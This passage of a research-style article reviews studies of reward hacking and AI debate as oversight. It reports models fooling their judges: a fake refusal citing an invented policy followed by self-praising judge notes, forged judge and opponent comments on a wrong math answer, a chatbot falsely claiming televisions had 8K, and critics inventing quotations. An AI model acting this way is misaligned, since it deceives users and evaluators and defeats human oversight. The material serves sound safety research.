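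The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story. The model in training received only about the first 480 tokens (word fragments) of each story, out of an average of about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and found that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable from the shortened text. In their rerun of the original experiment, the trained model chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time, regardless of the question.

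They then gave the full story to both models, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and asked for the reasoning before the answer. This time, the same kind of reward taught the model to read the story, and accuracy rose during training from 49%, which is what guessing would achieve, to 72%.

Chandna and colleagues also tested the newer model and prompts with the story withheld again. Accuracy stayed near chance, which confirms that access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. Unlike in the original set-up, accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, so they say that reward hacking had already disappeared. This definition of reward hacking is narrow, because a model that earns more reward while still guessing may well have learned to sound better. The result also makes it harder to attribute the original decline entirely to the missing text,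 since changing the model and prompts was enough to stop it.

Wen's team told the critics that it had limited the information on purpose, because real raters also have limited information. But the original paper does not mention this, and a company that wanted a model to answer questions about documents would normally let the model read them. The reading results are therefore poor evidence of what happens in well-run RLHF.

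The programming results are harder to dismiss. About 30% of the problem descriptions were cut short, but the rest were complete. The reward came from running tests, which do not need a story. A limit of 384 tokens on each program may have encouraged the cramped code that confused the students. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this task or either of the human studies, so the measured rise in wrong answers that people approved still stands for those particular models.

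The dispute also shows how missing evidence changes what a reward can teach. In the win formula, the extra reward for being right equals the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. A judge who never sees the story can reward only how plausible the argument sounds. If the model hasn't seen the relevant passage either, its arguments for right and wrong answers will look much the same, so the gap, and with it the extra reward for being right, will be close to zero.

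The human readers were not much better off, because access to the evidence helps someone decide only if they have time to use it. They had three minutes for a passage of 5,000 tokens, which is roughly 3,700 words and takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace.

### When the judge is a language model

An LLM judge can read the whole passage in seconds, and a recent one can reason about it at length before giving a score. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such reasoning makes a judge safe to train on. Their standard of quality was gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, which scored answers to general requests from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores. Some gave a score at once, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating the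 large model's reasoning. The smaller judges' scores then served as the reward for training other models.

Every model trained on a judge that did not reason ended up hacking that judge. The small judge's scores rose towards 9 while the large judge's scores fell. Making the small judge bigger only delayed the hacking. Giving written criteria for each request did not prevent it, and neither did penalizing the model for drifting from the starting model.

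Models trained on the reasoning judges seemed to do much better. Their scores from the large judge rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 rounds of training and then sharply. When the researchers read the answers of the most successful model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, they found it had learned to fool the large judge as well.

One user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to succeed. The model refused, claiming that the platform's policy did not allow it to write text. It then added a line announcing the end of the response, a note praising the response for correctly refusing, and an invented policy that banned this kind of request. The researchers found the same strategy in all of the more than 100 answers they inspected. They rewrote the large judge's instructions several times to warn it about the trick, without success.

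The trick also worked on a judge that had played no part in the training. Arena-Hard is a public test in which GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, compares answers with those of a reference model. On creative writing, the Llama model scored 89.6%, between two much more capable models, Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). Models trained in the same way from two other starting points did not do as well, so the result may depend partly on Llama.

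Checking the judges beforehand would not have predicted much of this. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the large judge, the best judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and the smaller of the two reasoning judges scored 85.9. Yet training with the judge without reasoning eventually lowered the large judge's scores, while training with the smaller reasoning judge raised them. Those higher scores were wrong, because the large judge was now the one making mistakes. A developer who relied on the scores and the public test without reading the answers would have concluded that reasoning had solved the problem.

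### Making the judge answer first

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied a simpler case in which every answer is clearly right or wrong. Qwen3-4B, the smaller model from the Old Bailey experiment, answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers and trained on those judgments. Zhou kept an answer key that the judge never saw. The model had to answer without working through the problem at length, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers that it could pass off as correct.

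At the start, 21% of the answers were right. The judge accepted 96% of the right answers and 65% of the wrong ones, so 72% passed overall. After two rounds of training to win the judge's approval, the pass rate was 94%, but accuracy was 20%. When Zhou rewarded agreement with the answer key instead, the pass rate was not inflated in this way.

Subtracting accuracy from the win formula shows how large the gap can become:

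P(win) − P(right) = P(wrong) × P(accepted if wrong) − P(right) × P(rejected if right)

The win rate can therefore exceed accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers. When the model could reason at length and started at 84% accuracy, training produced a gap of only about 9 points. A judge of this kind does the most damage on problems the model usually gets wrong, which are also where the model most needs to improve.

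Adding more judges did not solve the problem. Zhou assembled a panel of three judges from different developers that accepted an answer only if all three agreed. Training the model with only its own verdicts as the reward raised the share of wrong answers the panel accepted from 44% to 65%. When Zhou used the panel itself as the reward, that share rose from 41% to 73%. A larger judge outside the panel also accepted more wrong answers, rising from 56% to 85%. All these judges respond to how plausible an answer looks, so an error that looks plausible to one will often look plausible to the rest.

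A judge told to recompute the answer before deciding still accepted 72% of wrong answers. That fell to 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before making any comparison, even though the other answer was in view throughout. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself. This judge could solve about 93% of the problems, so working independently it should have accepted at most 7% of wrong answers. The 72% rate shows that the judge was following the answer in front of it when it was supposed to be recomputing.

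Zhou also trained a model on verdicts from a judge that solved each problem without seeing the model's answer. This judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs, which prevented the hacking, but the model's accuracy in mathematics hardly rose.

Having a judge write its own solution first helps only if the judge can do the task. In a programming test, Zhou had AI judges choose the best of 16 programs, then measured how much more often they approved their choice than it worked. For a judge with 8 billion parameters, writing a solution first cut this gap from 38 percentage points to 23. For a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 points to 64.

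The method also needs answers that a program can compare. A judge that solves 93% of the problems alone can more or less provide the answer key, so the method turns the judge into a slightly unreliable verifiable reward. It helps less with essays and advice, where developers have no answer key and need a judge most. Zhou suggests that an opponent who points out errors may help in other cases.

### Ratings after the consequences

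A user who rates advice right after receiving it has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice influences that prediction. In its first explanation of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea that does not require months of waiting. They simulated what happens after the advice and then asked for the rating.

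The main experiment used a shopping chatbot that had a table of the prices and features of three products. The customer could not see the features and had a particular requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. A language model played the customer, decided whether to buy, and compared the service from two chatbots. In one kind of training, the simulated customer gave its verdict immediately, and in the other it did so only after learning whether the purchase met the requirement.

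Liang and colleagues also scored how well each customer had really done. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1. The score for a suitable product was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the cheapest scored 1 and one at twice that price scored 0.5.

As a chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose while their real results got worse, eventually falling below zero. In one example, it claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. The chatbot trained on later ratings told the customer that none had it.

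The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of the two chatbots. Each person rated the service twice, before and after learning how any purchase had turned out. Buyers could return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the outcome was known (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
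| Real result for the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, measured by returns | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots' immediate ratings were almost identical. The delay barely lowered initial satisfaction, so the false claims had not made people noticeably happier at the time. A trial like the one OpenAI ran before its update would have found no meaningful difference between the chatbots, although customers of the first would on average have been better off buying nothing.

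Even an imperfect simulation can remove the incentive to lie. Falsely saying that a television has 8K resolution may persuade the customer to buy it, but it doesn't change the simulated television that arrives. An inaccurate simulation may still reward bad advice by mistake, but the chatbot cannot improve the simulated outcome by describing the product more favourably.

This protection has a gap, because in the study with real people, those who bought nothing received no further information before their second rating. A chatbot that wrongly dismissed a good television would therefore not have been rated lower for the mistake, much like the booking model that talked users out of their trips. Liang and colleagues also trained a version with complete information about outcomes, which should make such errors easier to catch.

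Shopping is also an easy case because the outcome is simple and already listed in the table. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to quit a job may not know for years whether the advice was good, and will never see how the other choice would have turned out. A simulation would have to invent both futures, and the rating would depend on how realistic they were.

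## Debate before a judge: when the better case is the true one

Zhou suggested that an opponent who points out errors might help a judge who has no answer key. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei had already proposed training models against such an opponent. In their proposal, two equally capable models argue before a judge who knows less than either, and each earns its reward by winning the verdict.

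### How a debate works

Two models receive a question and each state an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number. The game is zero-sum, and the judge picks as winner the model that gave the most true and useful information. Unlike lawyers in court, the models may choose what to argue for, even if that means choosing the same answer, so the rules do not force either to defend something false. After training, people can use a model's opening answer without holding the debate.

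Debate still uses an outcome reward for persuading a decider. Irving and colleagues expect it to produce honest models because they think it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie" in such a game. If so, lying models will keep losing to opponents that expose them, and training will favour models that tell the truth persuasively. They leave it to experiments to determine whether this holds for a given kind of question and judge.

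Suppose someone asks two models where to go on holiday, and one answers Alaska and the other Bali. A judge who heard only these answers might choose Bali because it sounds warmer. The first model then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that the express passport service takes only two weeks. The judge now has to decide only how long a passport takes, which is easy to look up, rather than which destination is better overall. If the two weeks are correct and the first model has no other objection, it concedes. It would lose the debate if it changed its answer to Hawaii, because that wouldn't show that Alaska was better than Bali.

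A debate therefore follows only one of the many possible lines of argument. The judge can still learn something about the others, because a strong opponent would have attacked the weakest point it could find.

The same method can settle questions that are far too large for a judge to work through. Suppose a model claims that there are 26 prime numbers up to 100, when there are 25. The opponent asks for the count in each half of the range. The two counts must add up to 26, so at least one is wrong, and the opponent picks a half with a wrong count for the model to split again.

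| Range in dispute | Primes claimed | Actual primes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 26 | 25 |
| 51 to 100 | 11 | 10 |
| 76 to 100 | 5 | 4 |
| 89 to 100 | 3 | 2 |
| 89 to 94 | 2 | 1 |
| 89 to 91 | 2 | 1 |
| 91 | 1 | 0 |

The judge only has to check some additions and notice that 91 is 7 × 13. A range of a billion numbers would take about 30 rounds.

Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this. If a judge can check short claims quickly and both debaters play perfectly, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, a large class of problems that includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. A judge who checks one model's answer without hearing an opponent can settle only questions in NP, where a right answer comes with a proof that is quick to check.

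Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that could see only six bright pixels. When the pixels were random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When two programs took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images. That fell to 74.4% if the liar did not have to name a false digit in advance. The liar could choose misleading pixels but could not invent any. Irving and colleagues treat this restriction as a condition for debate to work, since nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden.

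### Flaws that nobody can find

In the primes example, the opponent wins by knowing how many primes are in every range. The theorem gives debaters unlimited computing power, so they already know these counts, but real models have to work them out. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported on debates between people, mostly on physics questions. In what is now called the obfuscated-arguments problem, someone defending a false answer could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

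Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows it is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, and both debaters know it, but the honest one can't tell which. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one splits the chosen range in the same way, and they will almost certainly end up at a small range that contains no factor.

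Barnes and Christiano do not expect this trick to work, because a judge could learn that factors are hard to find and stop treating the opponent's silence as a concession. The physics arguments contained no such clue. A debater built one by choosing a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and had about an even chance of being true if it were wrong, then supporting that claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the argument contained some false steps, and the debater didn't know which ones.

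A flawed argument can look the same to a judge as a sound one. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and fails if any of them is wrong. A judge who checks 100 steps at random will miss a single false step 90% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only when an argument is small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors. They believed many important decisions rest on arguments that are neither.

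### Protocols that tolerate unknown flaws

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents rules under which an honest debater with limited computing power can win even against a far more powerful liar. But the debaters must write out the entire argument, which gives up the main advantage of following a single line of argument.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. If the prover is right, it earns more the further off the probability was. If it names the wrong direction, the same rule sets how much it loses.

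Suppose that one of ten subclaims is false and neither model knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false:

average gain = 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

The prover gains nothing on average from a flaw it cannot locate itself, and the estimator only has to report its own uncertainty accurately.

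A dishonest estimator could exploit the same rules by expressing a little doubt about every step of a sound argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion:

chance that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × the largest chance that any one subclaim is wrong

For a chain of ten steps that must all be right, ρ is 10. For a claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do, ρ is only 4, no matter how many studies there are.

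The paper proves that a prover who knows the answers to all its subclaims and uses a stable argument is guaranteed a positive payoff against any estimator, and that for any dishonest prover there is an estimator, with somewhat more computing power, that keeps the prover's average payoff low. A true claim with no stable argument loses, so the rules err towards rejection. The first version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which undermined the main theorem, and a revision of July 2026 corrected it.

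The result has practical limits. The computation the estimator needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each step, so each step can have only a few. The protection against lying holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The guaranteed payoff also shrinks quickly as the debate gets deeper. With ρ = 4 and a decomposition three levels deep, it is 1/256 on a scale from −1 to 1, which would be a weak signal to train on.

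*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gave simpler rules for the same kind of argument. The first debater breaks the claim into subclaims and says which are true. If the opponent shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, the first debater loses at once. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

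Suppose the first debater argues that most of 99 published papers support a statistical method by claiming that 66 of them do. If most do not, at most 49 support it, so the debater is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Checking one of the 66 at random would then reveal an error at least about 26% of the time. If the debater had claimed that only 50 papers supported it, a single error could overturn the majority, and a random check might find that error only 2% of the time. The opponent could then win by objecting that the argument was too sensitive to error.

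If each paper's findings needed a similar argument, and each part of that argument needed another, the chance of catching a lie in one debate would be at least 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 1 in 64. About 190 debates would give a 95% chance of catching it, and the judge would rule on one small claim in each. Checking everything would take nearly a million rulings.

This guarantee holds for every question, and honesty is each debater's best policy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also proved that no other set of rules that uses human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers can need substantially fewer rulings on arguments of this kind. The result makes Barnes and Christiano's idea of a robust argument precise, but it doesn't remove the limit they described. Debate still can't settle an argument with 1,000 steps that all have to be right unless someone checks most of the steps.

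Both newer protocols also assume that the judge answers the final question correctly. In Li and colleagues' rules, the first debater wins if its last claim matches the human's verdict, which they treat as the truth. Experiments are needed to test whether people and models give such verdicts reliably.

### Judges who cannot see the evidence

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer without an opponent. The judge can usually ask the consultant questions. In many versions, the researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Consultancy is a rough stand-in for RLHF, where a model also has to convince a rater without opposition.

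In early studies, how much debate helped depended on what the judge could see. Khan and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about a story that only the debaters could read, and found that debate between strong models helped weaker judges. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), both human and model judges became more accurate as the debaters got stronger. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also gave judges tasks with nothing hidden from them, such as mathematics and coding, and found that on these, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge to answer directly. Some of the earlier gain may therefore have come from debaters quoting a text the judge had never seen.

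In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues report five experiments with a total of 507 people. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar development in science or technology, read an argument and chose again. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended an assigned statement in three turns of up to 100 words.

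Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. After a consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although the consultancy made people more confident.

The size of the debate effect is uncertain. The percentages correspond to 38 right answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 afterwards. A group that starts below 50% on two-way questions would tend to improve even if people switched answers at random, and people tossing coins would get 53 or more right about 9% of the time. In a separate group, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after people read the debates but before they discussed them with others. That gain was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, but random switching is a poor explanation for it because the group started near 50%. Together, the two results make it likely that the debates helped.

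Combining several people's verdicts also helped. When Carro and colleagues grouped the answers and weighted each vote by the person's confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% afterwards. Discussion after a debate added almost nothing to accuracy.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rhetoric could sway a human judge even when an opponent could reply. The debates were about four detective stories with known culprits, which the judges had not read. One model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, and the researchers told both not to invent facts. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's later speeches to exploit a known bias, by repeating a piece of information from early on, adding a logical fallacy, using technical jargon or making the speeches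 longer.

Each of 369 people judged one debate and received a small bonus if they named the culprit. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used the manipulation, whether that side was right or wrong (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four methods ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself.

The researchers tried each rewritten debate on six language models beforehand and kept it only if at least one model's verdict moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. The 8.6 points are therefore a poor estimate of the effect of jargon or long speeches in an ordinary debate. But a reward for winning would also favour whichever arguments happened to move the judge, so the selection makes the test more relevant to training.

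People were also right more often when the true accuser spoke first, 63% of the time compared with 41%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order, but each story had a fixed order, and the true accuser went first in only two of the four. Those two stories may have been easier. Either way, people were right only about half the time overall, although they had heard both sides and nobody had invented evidence. The stories were hard because the innocent suspect in each was the one earlier readers had most often blamed.

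### Judges who can see the whole task

The model judges in Carro and colleagues' study had an advantage over the human judges, because their training data probably included many of the facts. Without debate, GPT-5.2 was right 85% of the time, and debate raised that to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 also started at 85% but fell to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%, which is no better than guessing.

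Debate gave mixed results when the models were instructed to hold false beliefs about a topic so that they had something to learn. It raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13% to 8%. A model with such instructions is also supposed to revise its view if the arguments are good enough, so it may stay wrong because it is following its instructions. This makes it a doubtful substitute for a judge who is really mistaken.

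Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied tasks where the judge could see everything it needed. A strong model proposed an answer to a programming problem or to an abstract visual puzzle from the ARC-AGI-2 test. A second copy of the strong model acted as a critic, agreeing or disagreeing with the answer and giving reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. In the comparison, the strong model also chose its own answer and argued for it, but there was no critic.

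The gains below are in macro-F1, which averages performance on right and wrong answers, so a judge gets little credit for approving everything. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the answer for itself, among reviewed transcripts in which it reached the right verdict.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
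|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

A simpler prompt for the judge halved the third gain to 7.3 points. In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong. In the other two, the critic was only about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's view instead of testing it. These two weaknesses appeared together, so the five pairings cannot show which matters more.

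Where debate helped, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers at nearly the same rate. In training, this would widen the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, which would increase the extra reward for being right. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant did not produce the same gain, so the extra text alone does not explain it.

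Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Irving and colleagues expected each reply to bring the dispute closer to something the judge could settle, but here the first criticism often did that by itself, for example by naming an input on which the program would fail.

A later post by the same team, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal), adds mathematics problems and makes the judges look less careful. With the larger Qwen pair on code, the judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, which accounts for some of the difference. Elasky and colleagues think much of the gain probably came from judges "rubber stamping" a better classifier, despite instructions to verify the answers. This does not contradict the transcript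 review, because a judge can work through a problem and still defer to the critic.

The mathematics results also show that a judge can do worse after hearing an unopposed argument than after hearing none. The same Qwen judge scored 0.641 when it saw only the proposed answer, 0.535 when the proposer also argued for it (consultancy), and 0.690 in a full debate. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 in debate, well above its 0.682 in consultancy but no better than its 0.750 with the answer alone. Comparing debate only with consultancy can therefore make debate look useful when the judge would have done just as well without hearing any arguments.

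### What the judge can check

These results are fairly consistent with the idea that debate helps when it gives the judge something new that the judge can test. Khan's judges had never seen the story, so a debater could supply facts they lacked. Kenton's judges already had the whole problem, and another argument often added little. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' study did add something, because a failing input is hard to think of but easy to try. Carro's human judges also learned new facts but could check them only by comparing the two sides, which may be why they were still wrong in about four cases out of ten.

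The detective stories were harder to settle because the two sides mostly disagreed about what the facts meant. Among the 242 people who explained their verdicts, those who concentrated on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other things, such as motive or opportunity. Liu and colleagues point out that this is only a correlation, and careful readers may have been more likely to notice the physical evidence. Still, it suggests a simple experiment in which judges would have to identify the evidence behind each accusation before deciding.

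None of the three studies from 2026 tested the procedure that the theorems describe. Their judges weighed a whole exchange and then gave a verdict on the original question. In the theoretical protocols, the debate continues until a single small claim is left, and the result depends on that claim. Jargon might sway a judge choosing between two theories of a crime, but it would hardly help a debater who must argue that 91 is prime. The experiments are evidence about debates that stop early, which may be the only practical kind for many questions people care about.

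The judge's rubber stamping matters more once the critic is rewarded for winning. Elasky's critic was free to agree with a right answer and earned nothing by persuading the judge. One commenter on the post objected that this was a grading aid, not adversarial debate, and the team agreed that it wasn't adversarial. A judge who defers to such a critic does well as long as the critic is better informed and has no reason to mislead. A critic rewarded for defeating the other side would have a reason to attack right answers too, and a judge who didn't check would accept those attacks just as readily.

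## AI models trained to win debates

The critic in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues was not rewarded for winning, but a team at Google DeepMind has since trained one that was. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether an opponent would stop a model from learning to fool its judge. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an LLM judge supplies the reward.

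### One model in two roles

A single model, comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both solver and critic. The solver answered a competition mathematics problem and showed its working, and the critic read the solution and wrote a short critique. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that stayed unchanged during training. It read the exchange and decided whether the solver's final answer was right. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. The solver started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

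The judge voted eight times on each exchange, and the two roles divided the votes:

solver's reward = votes for the solver / 8

critic's reward = 1 − solver's reward

If six votes went to the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critic lost some of its reward if it exceeded a word limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The limit did not cover the critic's reasoning, which the solver and the judge could not see.

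In earlier debate training, such as in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, researchers told each debater which answer to defend, and half the time that answer was wrong. In the later training with a solver and a critic, the solver could choose its own answer, but the critic gained whenever the solver lost.

The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure the results, except in one of two comparisons. In the first, they trained the solver without a critic. In the second, they trained it directly on the true answers, which gave a rough upper limit.

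They tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient. If the judge accepts A right answers and B wrong ones, and rejects C right answers and D wrong ones, the coefficient is

(A × D − B × C) / √((A + B)(A + C)(D + B)(D + C))

A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge that guesses scores about 0. The judge in the first section's table scores 0.62 at the start. When the model gets better at passing off errors as correct, its win rate rises from 66% to 78%, but the judge's score drops to 0.35. If the judge's score falls while the model's reward rises, that is therefore good evidence of judge hacking.

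### What the critic changed

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while the judge's verdicts matched the truth less and less. Accuracy rose, peaked and then fell. The solver had learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such comments, and by 60% nearly all did. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

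In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to the top of a secretary's pile during the day, in order, and the secretary types from the top. Letter 8 is done by lunchtime, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters after lunch. The solver answered 128 by counting only the orders that begin with letter 9. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch or may reach it at any point in the afternoon. After its mistake, the solver added made-up remarks from the judge and from an opponent who could find no flaws, and the real judge accepted the answer.

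A trick like this works on any problem. That may be why the gap between rewards on practice problems and rewards on new problems was much smaller when the rewards came from the judge than when they were based on the true answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one question to the next, while mathematical skill is more specific to the question.

With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak.

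| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.63% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.74% |
| True answers | 77.30% |

The researchers say that debate recovered 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the truth:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 45%

This percentage is much less certain than it looks. Given the published error margins on the three accuracies, it could be anywhere from roughly 15% to 75%. Even those margins are too narrow, because they were calculated as if several attempts at the same problem were independent. The figure for true answers also comes from a single run.

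The more useful result is that accuracy stayed up under debate training as training continued. The table compares each method at its peak accuracy, which the researchers could identify only because they had the answers. A developer without the answers would not know when to stop, and could easily train the lone solver well past its peak.

Slower training may explain some of the stability. To keep two roles stable, the researchers made each adjustment to the model a quarter of the size, and only half of each batch trained the solver. They do not report results for a solver trained alone at the slower rate. However, the debating solver stopped improving about 40% of the way through training and then held its level, so it does not appear to have been heading more slowly towards the same collapse.

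Two remedies that did not use an opponent failed. When the judge had to choose the better of two solutions, the solver hacked the judge faster than before. When the solver had to set out its work in short numbered steps, peak accuracy was lower, and accuracy then fell more steeply.

The published transcripts show how a critique could help. In one, the solver had to minimise an expression and assumed that a quantity could reach the lower end of a range. The critic replied that a cubic equation had one real root at this value, but the solution needed three. The judge did the calculation, agreed and rejected the answer. In another, the critic attacked a correct solution with a confused objection about sequences that begin with zero, and the judge checked this too and dismissed it. The judge's instructions had warned that the critic would look for flaws even in correct solutions. Wei and colleagues'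 simulated juror, by contrast, had instructions to believe whatever evidence the prosecutor revealed.

### A weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues repeated the test after turning off the judge's reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, so that it could solve very little on its own. Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit this judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed the decline in the judge's accuracy, and letting the solver reply to the critique slowed it further, bringing accuracy close to what the normal judge had achieved with a critic alone. The reply made no difference with the normal judge, whose verdicts were already staying accurate.

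The debates became less honest. The critic routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. In its replies, the solver used bold type, capitals and accusations against the critic. The solver's opening answers still improved, which is the main evidence that debate training can work even when the debaters behave badly.

### How the critic beat the judge

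In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer messages and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (also the paper's title), that accuracy then collapsed. The researchers think that debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless something restrains the players.

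Word limits prevented the collapse but did not make the critic honest. It used capitals and told the judge that the solution contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". It was more aggressive at 150 words than at lower limits and occasionally dominated the debate, but the solver's accuracy stayed stable.

The standard instructions called the critic an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded anything. A prompt that instead asked for the strongest evidence against every solution led to the same behaviour. The reward explains why, since conceding a right answer earns the critic almost nothing, while a quibble that wins one vote in eight earns 0.125.

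A 150-word limit also restricts good critiques. A subtle error may take more words than that to explain, so a critic that finds one may still lose to a wrong but well-presented solution.

The critic found it easier to recognise correct solutions than to convince the judge, so lack of ability was not the main obstacle to better critiques. In a separate experiment, the researchers froze the solver and rewarded the critic for classifying solutions correctly, which it learned to do reasonably well. When they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, possibly because the judge was too inconsistent to give a clear signal or too reluctant to change its mind.

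### Two related experiments

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker judge. That critic learned to make harsh, spurious attacks on every solution. In a longer version of the debate, it first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the last message, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct answers, yet the solver's accuracy kept rising.

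The win formula suggests how this is possible. Suppose the critic's attacks cut the acceptance of right answers from 90% to 40%, and of wrong answers from 30% to 5%. The judge now rejects most right answers, but they are still 35 percentage points more likely to win than wrong ones, so training still favours correct work. If the critic wins nearly every time, both acceptance rates approach zero, and so does the difference between them. This may have happened when DeepMind's critic had no word limit.

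Wells and colleagues also used easier problems, which their model could mostly solve before training, and they limited how long it could reason. Kenton and colleagues think the low difficulty led to that limit, and they regard their own harder problems as more realistic.

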